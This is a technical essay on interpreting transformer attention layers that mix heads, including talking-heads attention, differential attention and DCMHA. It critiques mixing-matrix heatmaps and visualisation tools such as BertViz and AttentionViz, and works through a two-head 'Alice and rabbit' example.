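Le Hou, one of the paper's authors, plotted the mixing matrices of a 12-layer BERT with 12 heads at every stage. The heatmaps show $P_l$, $P_w$ and their product $P_lP_w$, which is meant to represent both steps together. The entries of each matrix are rescaled to between −1 and 1.

Shazeer and colleagues point out that the entries on the main diagonal aren't much larger than the rest and that the matrices aren't sparse, meaning that few entries are near zero. They conclude that the heads exchange a lot of data. The conclusion is plausible, but the diagonal contributes nothing to it. Consider a layer with three heads and

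$$P_l=\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0\\0&0&1\\1&0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

If $P_l$ is a permutation matrix with an empty diagonal, each softmax head still takes its logits from exactly one query-key head, so the matrix renumbers the heads without mixing them. Renumbering the query-key heads of a trained model and reordering the rows of $P_l$ to match can also change the diagonal without changing the model's output. "Talking-Heads Attention" says that a weak diagonal is expected, because a query-key pair no longer belongs to any particular value vector.

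Sparsity is a better test, since renumbering the heads moves zeros around but doesn't create or remove them. A dense matrix means that many heads contribute to each result, but it doesn't show that this mixing is useful, because a randomly initialised matrix is also dense. TensorFlow's version starts both mixing matrices with the same kind of random values as the layer's other weights. The CaiT code in Hugging Face's *Class-Attention in Image Transformers (CaiT)* draws them from a narrow distribution around zero. If the BERT in the plots also started from random values, its heatmaps could have looked much the same before training. A plot of the initial matrices would have shown whether they did. The perplexity results are better evidence that mixing is useful.

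Reading individual cells is risky for a related reason. Multiply the query matrix of head $j$ by a number $c$, divide row $j$ of $P_l$ by $c$, and every mixed logit stays the same:

$$\frac{(P_l)_{ji}}{c}\cdot(c\,L_j)=(P_l)_{ji}\,L_j.$$

A bright row may therefore belong to a head with small logits and have little effect. The number $c$ can also be negative, which swaps the colours for positive and negative throughout the row. Readers can still compare cells within a row to see how strongly source head $j$ contributes to each softmax head. But they will more naturally want to know which source heads matter most to a given softmax head. That requires comparing cells in a column and knowing how much each source head's logits vary from token to token.

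In $P_w$, by contrast, the entries in a column share a common scale, because the rows of every softmax pattern sum to 1. These entries show how much each pattern contributes to one value head. Comparisons between columns are unreliable, because a change in the length of a head's value vectors can offset a change in the scale of its column.

The rescaling removes more information. Shazeer and colleagues don't explain how they did it. Dividing each matrix by its largest absolute entry would preserve signs and zeros but hide whether the coefficients are large or tiny. Mapping the smallest entry to −1 and the largest to 1 would also move zero. If the entries ran from −0.2 to 1, a coefficient of 0 would appear as −0.67, and a sparse matrix would be full of strong colour.

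### The product without the softmax

A deeper problem with the third set of heatmaps is that the layer never computes $P_lP_w$, because a softmax comes between the two matrices, as the paper acknowledges. Suppose one query-key head feeds two softmax heads with coefficients 1 and −1, and a value head adds their patterns with coefficients 1 and 1. The entry in the product is $1\times1+(-1)\times1=0$, which suggests that the query-key head has no influence on the value head.

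If the query-key head gives three tokens the logits 2, 0 and −2, and no other head contributes, the first softmax head gives them weights of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, and the second gives the same weights in reverse order. The mixed weights are then 0.88, 0.23 and 0.88. If the logits were all 0, each token would have a mixed weight of 0.67. The query-key head therefore favours tokens with extreme logits of either sign, but a cell with a value of zero can't show this influence.

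There is a case in which the product is informative. For one query token, write $a_i$ for its row of attention weights in softmax head $i$. A small change in the logits of source head $j$ changes the mixed weights of value head $v$ in proportion to

$$\sum_i (P_l)_{ji}\,(P_w)_{iv}\,\big(\mathrm{diag}(a_i)-a_ia_i^\top\big).$$

If all the softmax heads had the same weights, the bracket would be the same in every term, and the sum would equal the product's entry times that bracket. The product is therefore a fair summary when every head spreads its attention almost evenly. It is least reliable for heads with sharp and different patterns, the ones people usually want to look at.

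The paper also argues from numerical evidence that the matrices can't be simplified. All have determinants above $10^{-9}$ in size and smallest eigenvalues above $10^{-3}$, so the researchers call them well conditioned and say that no significant approximation is possible. These thresholds don't establish that, because a $12\times12$ diagonal matrix with eleven entries of 1 and one of 0.002 passes both, although replacing the small entry with 0 would hardly change it. A matrix of the same size with 0.1 all along the diagonal fails the determinant test, at $10^{-12}$, although all its directions are equally important. The identity matrix passes both tests, although it doesn't mix the heads at all. A more direct test would be to remove the weakest directions from the trained matrices and measure how much worse the model gets.

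A heatmap of the mixing matrix leaves out the biases that some versions of the layer include. The CaiT code, for example, adds a learned constant to each head after each mixing step. The bias added before the softmax has no effect because it shifts all the logits in a row equally, but the one added after the softmax changes every weight. With the 196 patches of a small CaiT image, a post-softmax bias of 0.01 adds 1.96 to the sum of each row.

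### Coefficients without tokens

Despite these problems, the heatmaps directly show how attention patterns in different heads connect. BertViz and AttentionViz have no view for this, though one of the experts who tried AttentionViz wanted to see it. A mixing matrix can be plotted without any input text, and with 12 heads it has 144 cells however long the text is. But it grows with the number of heads. Shazeer and colleagues got their best BERT results with 768 one-dimensional heads, a setting they considered impractical, and each mixing matrix in that model would have almost 590,000 cells.

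The heatmaps don't show how the heads behave on a particular text. A large coefficient in $P_l$ has no effect on a query whose logits in the source head are all equal, and the matrix doesn't show whether a head attends to the previous word, to a noun or to the first token. BertViz shows what a head attends to in a given text, provided it receives the right array.

With talking-heads attention, the array BertViz receives depends on the code. TensorFlow returns the weights after the second mixing, described as "Multi-headed attention weights", but doesn't return the softmax patterns. BertViz would therefore draw the weights applied to the value vectors, but it wouldn't show lines for negative weights. The PyTorch code for CaiT on Hugging Face returns no weights, so a user would first have to modify it.

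AttentionViz could still plot the queries and keys, and its two adjustments would remain harmless, because the softmax still cancels the shift after mixing. But nearby points would only indicate a large dot product in that source head. Depending on the mixing coefficient, that dot product could increase a softmax head's attention to the key, have no effect or, if the coefficient is negative, reduce it.

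CaiT's published attention maps avoid these difficulties because they come from two layers that Touvron and colleagues added at the end of the model, which use standard attention without mixing. The researchers plotted these layers because they are the only ones where the class token, a single vector used to classify the image, gathers information from the patches. In the first, the heads focus on the main object, and in the second they seem to take in more of its surroundings. In a tutorial for the Keras library, Paul (2022) rebuilt a small CaiT and drew the same kind of maps. The code also returns the mixed weights from the 24 earlier layers, 96 grids in all, but the tutorial plots only the eight maps from the last two.

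## A worked example: what standard views show when two heads are mixed

A BertViz drawing doesn't show how heads are mixed. A heatmap of the mixing matrix does, but it leaves out the text. A layer with two heads and four keys is small enough to work out by hand and shows what a reader would miss by looking only at the drawings.

In *Multi-Token Attention*, Golovneva, Wang and colleagues at Meta (2025) motivate their design with the question "Where did Alice see the rabbit?" The answer is in a sentence that mentions both Alice and the rabbit. In a standard layer, one head could find "Alice" and another could find "rabbit", but no step checks where the two matches occur together. Their method combines attention across heads and across neighbouring tokens. The example below uses their question with invented numbers and mixes only heads.

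Suppose the text has four sentences before the question. One mentions only Alice, one only the rabbit, one both and one neither. Earlier layers have gathered the content of each sentence at its full stop, so the layer has four keys to choose from. The Alice head gives a logit of 2 to every sentence that mentions Alice and 0 to the rest. The rabbit head does the same for the rabbit. In the order Alice only, rabbit only, both, neither, the logits are

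$$L_1=(2,0,2,0),\qquad L_2=(0,2,2,0).$$

Since $e^2\approx7.39$, the exponentials in each row sum to $2\times7.39+2=16.78$. The softmax therefore gives a weight of $7.39/16.78=0.44$ to each sentence with the right word and $1/16.78=0.06$ to each of the others. Neither head gives extra weight to the sentence that mentions both words.

### Adding the logits

A resulting head that adds the two heads' logits, each with a coefficient of 1, has logits $(2,2,4,0)$. The softmax turns these into weights of about $(0.105,0.105,0.776,0.014)$. The sentence that answers the question gets 78% of the attention, more than seven times as much as either sentence with only one of the words.

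| | Alice only | Rabbit only | Both | Neither | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice head, unmixed | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.44 | 0.06 | 1 |
| Rabbit head, unmixed | 0.06 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.06 | 1 |
| Average of the two | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.06 | 1 |
| Logits added | 0.105 | 0.105 | 0.776 | 0.014 | 1 |
| Rabbit logits subtracted | 0.776 | 0.014 | 0.105 | 0.105 | 1 |
| Half the rabbit weights subtracted | 0.41 | −0.16 | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.5 |

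When a user superimposes the two unmixed patterns in BertViz, the right sentence, which contains both words, looks about 1.6 times as strong as a wrong one, but the head that results from mixing them gives it 7.4 times the weight. With two heads switched on, BertViz draws each line at half its usual opacity. The two lines to the right sentence have an opacity of 0.22 each and overlap to give 0.39. The lines to the Alice-only sentence have opacities of 0.22 and 0.03 and overlap to give 0.24. Averaging the patterns, as attention rollout does, gives a ratio of 1.8.

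Both displays in effect add the patterns, but logit mixing multiplies them. A reader who knew that both coefficients were 1 could multiply the two unmixed patterns entry by entry and divide by the total, which gives 0.776 for the correct sentence, but the drawings don't show the coefficients. If the resulting head subtracted the rabbit logits instead, its logits would be $(2,-2,0,0)$ and the Alice-only sentence would get 0.776. The same two unmixed drawings therefore fit both a head that attends mostly to the correct sentence and one that attends mostly to the sentence with Alice but no rabbit.

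A drawing of the resulting head would correctly show a strong line to the right sentence. But it would look the same if a single ordinary head had computed the logits $(2,2,4,0)$, so it doesn't show that the head combines two searches.

### Subtracting weights

Mixing weights with positive coefficients singles out the right sentence much less clearly. With coefficients $m_1$ and $m_2$, the sentence with both words gets $0.44(m_1+m_2)$, and the two sentences with one word get $0.50(m_1+m_2)$ between them, so at least one of these two gets more than half as much weight as the right sentence. Golovneva and colleagues draw the same distinction for how they mix neighbouring tokens, which is multiplicative before the softmax and additive after it.

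Weight mixing can also subtract, and trained models often learn to do so. Take the Alice head's pattern and subtract half the rabbit head's:

$$A'_1=A_1-\tfrac12A_2\approx(0.41,\,-0.16,\,0.22,\,0.03).$$

The row sums to 0.5, because each source row sums to 1 and $1-\tfrac12=\tfrac12$. The layer adds 0.41 times the Alice-only sentence's value vector and subtracts 0.16 times the rabbit-only sentence's. If all four value vectors equalled $v$, a standard head would output $v$ and this head would output $v/2$.

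In BertViz, the line to the rabbit-only sentence disappears because browsers treat a negative opacity as 0. The line to the sentence with neither word is faintly visible, although its weight is less than a fifth as large in absolute value. The head subtracts the rabbit-only sentence, but a reader would conclude that the head ignores it.

The appearance of a single-colour heatmap depends on its scale. If the scale starts at 0, shown as white, the negative cell is also white and looks like a cell with no weight. Many plotting programs instead stretch the scale from the smallest value to the largest. Then −0.16 is white, 0.41 has the full colour, and 0.03 is a third of the way up the scale, so the sentence with neither word looks like a moderate target. An ordinary row of weights, $(0.50,0,0.33,0.17)$, would have the same shades.

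AttentionViz's sentence view has another problem: it rescales the remaining weights when a user hides a token. Yeh and colleagues don't give the formula, but the usual one divides each remaining weight by their total. If a user hid the Alice-only sentence, that total would be 0.09, and the other three weights would become −1.8, 2.5 and 0.33. With other coefficients, the total could be zero and the division would fail.

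Showing whether a weight is positive or negative is the easier fix. Vig's neuron view already colours positive and negative numbers differently, and a heatmap of mixed weights could do the same. The head view uses colour to identify the head, so it would need a different mark for negative weights, such as a dashed line.

Whether a display should preserve the row sum depends on what the model does with each head's result. Multi-Token Attention normalises it before the output projection, so doubling every weight in a row changes almost nothing, and only the weights' signs and proportions matter. Talking-heads attention has no such step, so halving every weight in a row halves the head's output.

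### Two exact pictures of weight mixing

Suppose the layer has a second resulting head that uses the rabbit head's pattern unchanged. Write $M_i=W_i^VW_i^O$ for the value and output matrices of resulting head $i$. The layer's output is then

$$Y=\big(A_1-\tfrac12A_2\big)XM_1+A_2XM_2=A_1XM_1+A_2X\big(M_2-\tfrac12M_1\big).$$

The middle expression has mixed patterns, while the one on the right has unmixed patterns, with the subtraction moved into a combined matrix.

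In the mixed picture, the rabbit-only sentence contributes through $M_1$ with a weight of −0.16. In the unmixed picture, the Alice head contributes 0.06 and the rabbit head contributes $0.44\times(-\tfrac12)=-0.22$, which also add up to −0.16. But a viewer of the unmixed picture sees a strong line from the rabbit head to this sentence, with a weight of 0.44, and cannot tell that the layer uses part of it for subtraction.

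Golovneva and colleagues derive the general case for two heads in an appendix. With coefficients $m_{ij}$, source head $j$ acts through

$$m_{1j}W_1^VW_1^O+m_{2j}W_2^VW_2^O=\begin{pmatrix}W_1^V&W_2^V\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}m_{1j}W_1^O\\ m_{2j}W_2^O\end{pmatrix}.$$

If each head's values have $d$ numbers, the matrix on the left of this product has $2d$ columns and the one on the right has $2d$ rows. Their product can therefore have a rank of up to $2d$, twice the maximum for an ordinary head. Golovneva and colleagues suggest this may help explain why head mixing is useful. They add that the increase is less than a true doubling, because the combined matrices of both source heads reuse the same four matrices. Shazeer and colleagues rewrote talking-heads attention in a similar way, absorbing $P_w$ into the values and outputs and $P_l$ into the queries and keys.

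The regrouping works only if every step from the weights to the output is linear, and normalising each head's result is not. Suppose the normalisation divides what resulting head $i$ produces at position $s$ by a number $r_{is}$, which depends on that result. For one input, a user could record these numbers and treat them as fixed. Source head $j$ would then act through $\sum_i (m_{ij}/r_{is})M_i$, which changes from one querying token to the next. The unmixed patterns are still usable, but a source head no longer has a single combined matrix for all positions. Golovneva and colleagues trained their models both with and without this normalisation, so the simple version of the regrouping applies only to the models without it.

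A reader can plot the mixed weights to see which sentences the layer adds and which it subtracts, or the unmixed patterns to see what each pair of query and key matrices matches. The unmixed patterns show this only if the model doesn't also mix logits.

The choice affects experiments too, because "deleting head 2" can mean deleting either a source head or a resulting head. Deleting the rabbit head as a source restores the first resulting head's row to $(0.44,0.06,0.44,0.06)$ and sets the second resulting head's weights to zero, since they all come from the rabbit head. Deleting the second resulting head removes only the term with $M_2$ and leaves the first resulting head's row at $(0.41,-0.16,0.22,0.03)$. A tool that labels its drawings "head 1" and "head 2" therefore needs to label them as source heads or resulting heads.

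### Why logit mixing has only one

The same regrouping doesn't work for logit mixing, because the mixed pattern in the example isn't a weighted sum of the unmixed ones. To give the Alice-only and rabbit-only sentences 0.105 each, both coefficients would have to be 0.21. The sentence with both words would then get $0.21\times0.88=0.185$, far below its actual 0.776. The exponential of a sum is a product, so no fixed coefficients can turn the unmixed patterns into the mixed one for every input.

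With logit mixing, the model never computes the unmixed patterns. It computes the Alice head's logits but doesn't apply a softmax to them alone. A tool that does so shows what the head would have attended to in a layer without mixing, but the model doesn't multiply any value vectors by those weights.

The result about rank does carry over, to the queries and keys. If $Q_j$ and $K_j$ are the queries and keys of source head $j$, the logits of resulting head $i$ are

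$$L'_i=\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}}\begin{pmatrix}m_{i1}Q_1&m_{i2}Q_2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}K_1&K_2\end{pmatrix}^\top.$$

An ordinary head with queries and keys of $2d_k$ numbers would have the same logits, as Golovneva and colleagues also show. Their derivation starts from the weight matrices and leaves out rotary position encoding, which their models use to rotate queries and keys by an amount that depends on the token's position. The formula above accounts for this rotation because it joins the vectors afterwards.

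One could also use the formula to adapt BertViz's neuron view, which works from one head's query and keys. For the Alice head, the current view would show a weight of 0.44 on the sentence with both words, but the model never uses that weight. With the joined vectors, the view would show a weight of 0.776 and which source head each component came from.

The code would have to keep dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$, the square root of the original key length. If it used the length of the joined vectors instead, it would shrink every logit by a factor of $\sqrt2$, and the reported weight would be 0.65.

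### AttentionViz with mixed logits

AttentionViz relies on distance in a head's query-key space to reflect that head's attention. Suppose each query and key in the example is a single number. Both heads have a query of 2, with keys of $(1,0,1,0)$ for the Alice head and $(0,1,1,0)$ for the rabbit head. These give the logits used so far.

On a plot of the Alice head, the Alice-only sentence and the sentence with both words lie at the same point because they have the same key. Shifting or scaling the keys cannot separate them. But the mixed head gives the Alice-only sentence a weight of 0.105 and the sentence with both words a weight of 0.776. The rabbit head's plot likewise fails to separate the rabbit-only sentence from the sentence with both words.

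This weakens the plots more as more heads contribute. If the source heads' logits are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and a resulting head adds them with equal coefficients, the correlation between one source head's logits and the mixed logits is $1/\sqrt H$ for $H$ heads. This is 0.71 for two heads, exactly as in the example, and 0.29 for twelve. So even if distance tracked a source head's dot products perfectly, it would be a poor guide to a resulting head's logits in a densely mixed layer.

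The joined vectors offer a repair. For resulting head $i$, give each token the query and key

$$\tilde q_s=\big(m_{i1}q_s^{(1)},\ldots,m_{iH}q_s^{(H)}\big),\qquad \tilde k_t=\big(k_t^{(1)},\ldots,k_t^{(H)}\big),$$

where $q_s^{(j)}$ and $k_t^{(j)}$ are the vectors of source head $j$. Their dot product is exactly $\sqrt{d_k}$ times the mixed logit. In the example, the four keys become the corners of a square, at $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(1,1)$ and $(0,0)$. The query of the head that adds logits is at $(2,2)$, closest to the corner for both words. The query of the head that subtracts the rabbit logits is at $(2,-2)$, closest to the corner for Alice only.

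This is a derivation and has not been tested. Yeh and colleagues measured their correlations on models whose heads don't mix, so those correlations don't apply to the joined space. AttentionViz's shift would still be harmless, but its scaling would need a separate factor for each source head instead of the single factor $c$. These factors would not change the logits, but they would change how much each source head contributes to the distances.

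The joined space could also let a reader compare positions between resulting heads, which AttentionViz's separate plots don't currently allow. The coefficients are all in the queries, so every resulting head has the same keys. With one shift and one set of factors for the whole layer, a single plot could show the shared keys once, with the queries of several resulting heads around them. But joining twelve heads with 64 numbers each gives vectors of 768 numbers, and reducing these to two dimensions will probably distort distances more than reducing vectors of 64 does. With Multi-Token Attention's groups of two heads, the vectors only double in length.

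This repair doesn't help with weight mixing, because no single dot product of joined queries and keys gives a weighted sum of two softmax outputs. For a layer that mixes only weights, AttentionViz's original plots are still a valid guide to the unmixed patterns. For a talking-heads layer, the joined space would describe the softmax patterns, but a reader would still need a picture of $P_w$ to see how the layer then mixes them.

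### What public code returns as "attention"

TensorFlow's talking-heads layer returns the weights after the second mixing. Tegridy Code's *X Trasformer Module* (2023), a modified copy of the PyTorch library x-transformers, implements the same design. It stores the logits before and after mixing and the softmax patterns, but not the mixed weights that multiply the values.

Suppose a talking-heads layer leaves the logits unchanged and subtracts half the rabbit head's weights from the Alice head's. TensorFlow's array and the softmax array from the PyTorch code would both record this computation accurately, but BertViz would draw them differently. For head 1, it would draw $(0.41,-0.16,0.22,0.03)$ from the TensorFlow array, omitting the line for the negative weight, and $(0.44,0.06,0.44,0.06)$ from the PyTorch array.

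The PyTorch code makes logit mixing easier to study because a user can compare the logits before and after mixing. But its convolution layer stores each mixing matrix with a row for each resulting head and a column for each source head, which is the transpose of the layout in TensorFlow and in the paper by Shazeer and colleagues. A user who plots matrices from both libraries without transposing one set would mistake source heads for resulting heads.

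Differential attention, which Microsoft researchers introduced in 2024, is the subtraction from the example built into a model. Each resulting head subtracts $\lambda$ times one softmax pattern from another, with the aim of cancelling attention to irrelevant text. For values $V$,

$$(A_1-\lambda A_2)V=A_1V-\lambda A_2V,$$

and public implementations use both sides of this equation. Microsoft's original code, in the file *multihead diffattn*, subtracts the weights first and then multiplies by the values. It returns only the layer's output, so a visualiser gets nothing. The version for Hugging Face's library by weak-kajuma (2024), in *modular diffllama*, multiplies each pattern by the values and subtracts the results. It never forms the subtracted pattern, and when it returns attention weights, they are the unsubtracted ones.

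Hugging Face's *DiffLlama* documentation describes the returned weights as those used for the weighted average in the attention heads. This is true of the two averages but omits the subtraction of one from the other. With the default settings, BertViz would draw 32 patterns for a layer with only 16 resulting heads, without marking which half of the patterns are subtracted.

A user could rebuild the subtracted patterns from this array if they knew $\lambda$ and which heads are paired. In the code by weak-kajuma, head 0 is paired with head 16, head 1 with head 17, and so on. Microsoft's file pairs neighbouring heads, such as 0 and 1, as does the pseudocode in Hugging Face's *Differential Transformer V2*, which subtracts outputs. The wrong pairing would produce plausible heatmaps of patterns that no head uses.

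The value of $\lambda$ also matters. DiffLlama has one $\lambda$ per layer, which starts training close to

$$\lambda_{\text{init}}=0.8-0.6\,e^{-0.3\ell}$$

in layer $\ell$, counting from zero. This is 0.2 in the first layer, 0.47 in the third and 0.79 in the last of the default 16. At the start of training, the rows of a subtracted pattern therefore sum to about 0.8 in the first layer and 0.2 in the last. The rows of the returned patterns sum to 1 in every layer.

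Row sums are a quick way to check which array a model returns. When the coefficients are fixed and the code adds no bias or dropout after the softmax, every row of a mixed pattern has the same sum, $\sum_jm_{ij}$ for resulting head $i$. If that sum isn't 1, or if any weight is negative, the array can't be a plain softmax output. Non-negative rows that sum to 1 are less conclusive, because the coefficients might add up to 1. To be sure, a user can multiply the array by the layer's value vectors and compare the product with what the code passes to the next step.

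## Mixing that changes with the input: one matrix for every pair of tokens

In the two-head example, adding the rabbit head's logits to the Alice head's singled out the sentence about both, and subtracting them singled out the sentence about Alice alone. In a layer with a fixed mixing matrix, the choice between adding and subtracting is set during training. *Improving Transformers with Dynamically Composable Multi-Head Attention* (Xiao, Meng and colleagues, 2024) introduced DCMHA, a design that computes new coefficients for each pair of tokens. The same resulting head could add the rabbit logits for "Where did Alice see the rabbit?" and subtract them for "Where was Alice without the rabbit?"

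### The Compose function

Take a query token $s$ and a key token $t$. Each of the $H$ heads has one logit for this pair, and $\ell_{st}$ is the column of these $H$ numbers. DCMHA's Compose function multiplies it by a matrix that belongs to this pair:

$$\ell'_{st}=M_{st}\,\ell_{st},\qquad M_{st}=B+D_sC_s^\top+\mathrm{diag}(g_s)+\hat D_t\hat C_t^\top+\mathrm{diag}(\hat g_t).$$

The matrix $B$ is static, like the mixing matrix in talking-heads attention. The next two terms depend only on the query token, and the two terms with hats depend only on the key token.

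$C_s$ and $D_s$ have $H$ rows and two columns. Multiplying by $C_s^\top$ reduces the $H$ logits to two numbers, and multiplying by $D_s$ maps these back to $H$ numbers, one per head. A small two-layer network computes both matrices from $x_s$, the token's vector at the layer's input. The gate $g_s=\tanh(x_sW_g)$ has one number between −1 and 1 for each head, which acts only on that head's logit.

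The softmax then turns the mixed logits into attention weights. A second Compose function, with its own parameters, mixes these weights in the same way before they multiply the values.

In practice the researchers replace $B$ with a skip connection, so each head starts from its own logit with a coefficient of 1 and the other terms adjust it. If a head's query gate and key gate are both −0.5, they cancel that 1, leaving only the other heads' logits and whatever the low-rank terms add. If both gates are near 1, they almost triple the head's own logit.

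The low-rank form is meant to reduce the number of coefficients. With 12 heads, a full matrix for one token has 144 coefficients, while $C_s$, $D_s$ and $g_s$ have $24+24+12=60$ in total. With 32 heads, the full matrix has 1,024 and the low-rank form has 160. This reduces both the work of producing the coefficients for every token and the work of applying them to every pair.

### Results from 405 million to 6.9 billion parameters

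Xiao and colleagues tested DCMHA in language models with 405 million to 6.9 billion parameters. By their estimate, it matched ordinary transformers trained with 1.7 to 2 times as much compute. The largest model, DCPythia-6.9B, is based on the open Pythia family and beat the standard Pythia-12B at predicting text and on downstream tasks. These models have only a decoder. Talking-heads attention had brought no gain in T5's decoder, but that result did not reliably indicate whether mixing heads would help large language models.

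An outside test found smaller gains. *Data-Adaptive Mahalanobis Metric Learning for Cross-Head Attention in Transformers* (2026) trained models of GPT-2's size, with 12 layers of 12 heads, on Wikipedia text. DCMHA lowered the loss from 1.07 to 1.05 on one dataset, from 1.06 to 1.05 on a second and from 1.09 to 1.08 on a mixture of the two. Differences this small should be checked with repeated runs. In an image classifier, DCMHA trailed standard attention after 100 passes through the data (67.9% against 69.0%) but led after 500 (81.7% against 79.5%). The paper proposes a competing design, so its researchers had no reason to favour DCMHA, but perhaps little reason to tune it.

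DCMHA's extra accuracy comes with lower speed and higher memory use. In the same paper's translation test, DCMHA had a latency of 8.1 milliseconds, compared with 7.3 for talking-heads attention. The survey *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) also names the added implementation overhead as DCMHA's main drawback.

### Full matrices in the talking-heads appendix

Input-dependent mixing is older than DCMHA. In an appendix from 2020, Shazeer and colleagues added "dynamic projections" to talking-heads attention. In the notation above, their matrix is

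$$M_{st}=B+F_s+G_t,$$

where $F_s$ and $G_t$ are full $H\times H$ matrices, each a linear function of one token's vector. There are no gates and no low-rank factors. The model trained well only if the parameters that generate these matrices started out small.

The table shows T5 models with static and dynamic mixing, scored on MNLI as before and on SQuAD, a question-answering test.

| Heads | Mixing | Log-perplexity (lower is better) | SQuAD | MNLI | Step time |
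|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Static | 1.641 | 91.38 | 86.19 | 0.18 s |
| 12 | Dynamic | 1.595 | 90.17 | 86.18 | 0.36 s |
| 24 | Static | 1.624 | 91.83 | 87.42 | 0.22 s |
| 24 | Dynamic | 1.587 | 90.17 | 85.94 | 0.53 s |
| 24, encoder only | Static | 1.655 | 91.63 | 87.00 | 0.21 s |
| 24, encoder only | Dynamic | 1.639 | 91.99 | 86.97 | 0.42 s |

Dynamic mixing clearly improved perplexity. Shazeer and colleagues report no improvement on downstream tasks, but with 24 heads, both scores fell by about 1.5 points. The drop mostly disappeared when only the encoder used mixing.

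Each of the four generated matrices (computed from the query or the key, and applied before or after the softmax) also lowered perplexity when used alone, from 1.641 to between 1.619 and 1.634. The best was computed from the query and applied after the softmax, and it added only 0.01 seconds to a step. The two computed from the key added 0.06 and 0.07 seconds.

With 12 heads, generating full matrices adds $4\times768\times144=442{,}368$ parameters per layer, an increase of 19%. With 24 heads the increase is 75%, because the number of added parameters grows with the square of the number of heads, whereas DCMHA's factors grow only in proportion to the number of heads.

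The tests differ too much to show that the low-rank form explains DCMHA's better downstream results. Shazeer and colleagues fine-tuned an encoder-decoder model on the tasks, whereas the Pythia comparison used pretrained decoder-only models without fine-tuning.

### Why a single heatmap no longer works

A static mixing matrix for 12 heads fits in a heatmap of 144 cells. DCMHA has such a matrix for every query-key pair, so for a text of 512 tokens one Compose function has

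$$12\times12\times512\times512=37{,}748{,}736$$

coefficients. That is twelve times as many numbers as in the layer's attention patterns. A model that masks later tokens uses about half of them, but each layer has two Compose functions, and a model with 12 layers has 24. For DCPythia-6.9B, with 32 heads per layer and a text of 2,048 tokens, one Compose function has 4.3 billion.

Averaging over all pairs of tokens would give a single heatmap again, but it would hide how the mixing changes with the input. If the coefficient on the rabbit head is 1 for one question and −1 for another, the average is 0, and the cell looks the same as one for a head that never contributes.

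Input-dependent coefficients also break two rules that held for static mixing. One is that all rows of a resulting head's mixed pattern have the same sum, so comparing row sums was a quick way to check the array a model returns. In DCMHA the sum can change from one query token to the next, so unequal sums don't indicate a fault.

DCMHA also breaks the other rule, that adding a constant to all of a source head's logits in a row changes nothing because the softmax cancels it. Suppose a head has logits of 0 for two tokens, whose key gates are 0 and 0.5. With the skip connection and no other terms, the mixed logits are both 0, and each token gets half the attention. Adding 2 to both source logits makes the mixed logits $1\times2=2$ and $1.5\times2=3$, and the weights become 0.27 and 0.73. AttentionViz's shift of the keys relies on the cancellation, so with DCMHA it would remove something the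 model uses.

### What researchers have plotted

Xiao and colleagues include a small case study in an appendix. One plot shows the composition for a single pair, with "of" as the query and "burger" as the key, and another follows one of the key-side factors along the sequence. The pair resembles those in the synthetic tasks released with their code, *DCFormer*. In one of these, Ruth has a sweater and a handgun, Steven has a taxi, and the model must answer "vehicle" to complete a sentence about the kind of thing Ruth does not have. At the final "of", the model has to find the object that isn't Ruth's and name its category, perhaps using different heads for the two steps. The plots give one concrete example, but a single chosen pair can't establish how often the layer mixes heads in that way.

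The repository's front page describes code for training and running the models, but no visualisation tool. The team's next project, *MUDDFormer* (Xiao, Meng and colleagues, 2025), mixes the outputs of layers instead of heads. For each token, the model computes how much to take from every earlier layer. Each of these weights depends on one token, so their number grows with the length of the text, not its square, and they fit in a grid of tokens by layers.

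The researchers who retested DCMHA plotted an input-dependent matrix between heads, but for their own design, DAMCHA. A network averages the token vectors of the whole input and turns the result into one large matrix, with a block $M_{ij}$ for every pair of heads. This gives one matrix per input, which is small enough to show as a heatmap. In a model that generates text, an average over the whole sequence would include tokens the model has yet to predict, so this method suits models that see all their input at once. Heatmaps from an image model show fairly uniform blocks after the first pass through the training data. After 50 passes, the diagonal blocks are strong and the others have visible structure, which the researchers interpret as cooperation between heads.

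The formula for the attention logits doesn't support this interpretation. Head $i$ uses only the sum of its row of blocks,

$$m_i=\sum_jM_{ij}.$$

Adding any matrix to $M_{12}$ and subtracting it from $M_{11}$ leaves head 1's behaviour unchanged but changes the off-diagonal block in the heatmap. The paper also reports that deleting the off-diagonal blocks of trained models made their best outputs worse. But deleting them changes the sums, so we would expect some harm whether or not the blocks represent an exchange between heads.

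### Smaller displays for DCMHA

DCMHA's 37.7 million coefficients contain far less information than their number suggests. Since $M_{st}$ is a static part plus a query part plus a key part, any two query tokens and any two key tokens satisfy

$$M_{st}-M_{s't}-M_{st'}+M_{s't'}=0.$$

With the skip connection in place of $B$, the factors and gates of the 512 tokens determine every matrix exactly. These are $512\times(60+60)=61{,}440$ numbers, a reduction by a factor of about 600. None of the design options below has been tested with users. The paper's case study comes close to two of them, but only with static plots of one example.

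**Factors per token.** A tool could show what each token contributes as a query and as a key, without losing any of the coefficients. The raw factors are hard to read, though, because a large entry in $C_s$ has no effect if the matching column of $D_s$ is close to zero, and different pairs of factors can have the same product. It would be better to draw the product $D_sC_s^\top$ with the gates added to its diagonal. When the reader points at a token, two grids of 144 cells would appear, one for its role as a query and one for its role as a key. To get the mixing for a pair, the reader would still have to add a query grid to a key grid mentally, and neither grid shows the logits that the coefficients multiply.

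The gates for the 512 tokens are 12,288 numbers, which fit in two heatmaps with a row per head and a column per token. A reader could quickly see that a head is suppressed at, say, every punctuation mark. But the gates don't show the exchange between heads, which is the purpose of a view of head mixing. They also don't fully determine how much of its own logit a head keeps, because the low-rank terms have diagonal entries too. With gates of −0.3 and −0.2, the coefficient appears to be 0.5 (1 − 0.3 − 0.2), but if the diagonal entries add 0.4, it is actually 0.9.

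For **one selected pair** of tokens, a tool can draw the full matrix in 144 cells, and can add a second matrix of the same size for the mixing after the softmax. This is the most exact of the three displays, and it would fit into BertViz, where the reader could click a line between two tokens and see how the heads combined to produce it. Multiplying each coefficient by its source head's logit would improve the display, because each row would then add up to the resulting head's mixed logit. Its weakness is that the reader has to choose the pair. A text of 512 tokens has 131,328 pairs even with a mask, and a reader who looks at three of them may well pick three unusual ones. A large mixed logit also doesn't guarantee a large attention weight.

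The three displays would work best together, with the per-token grids serving to find pairs worth opening.

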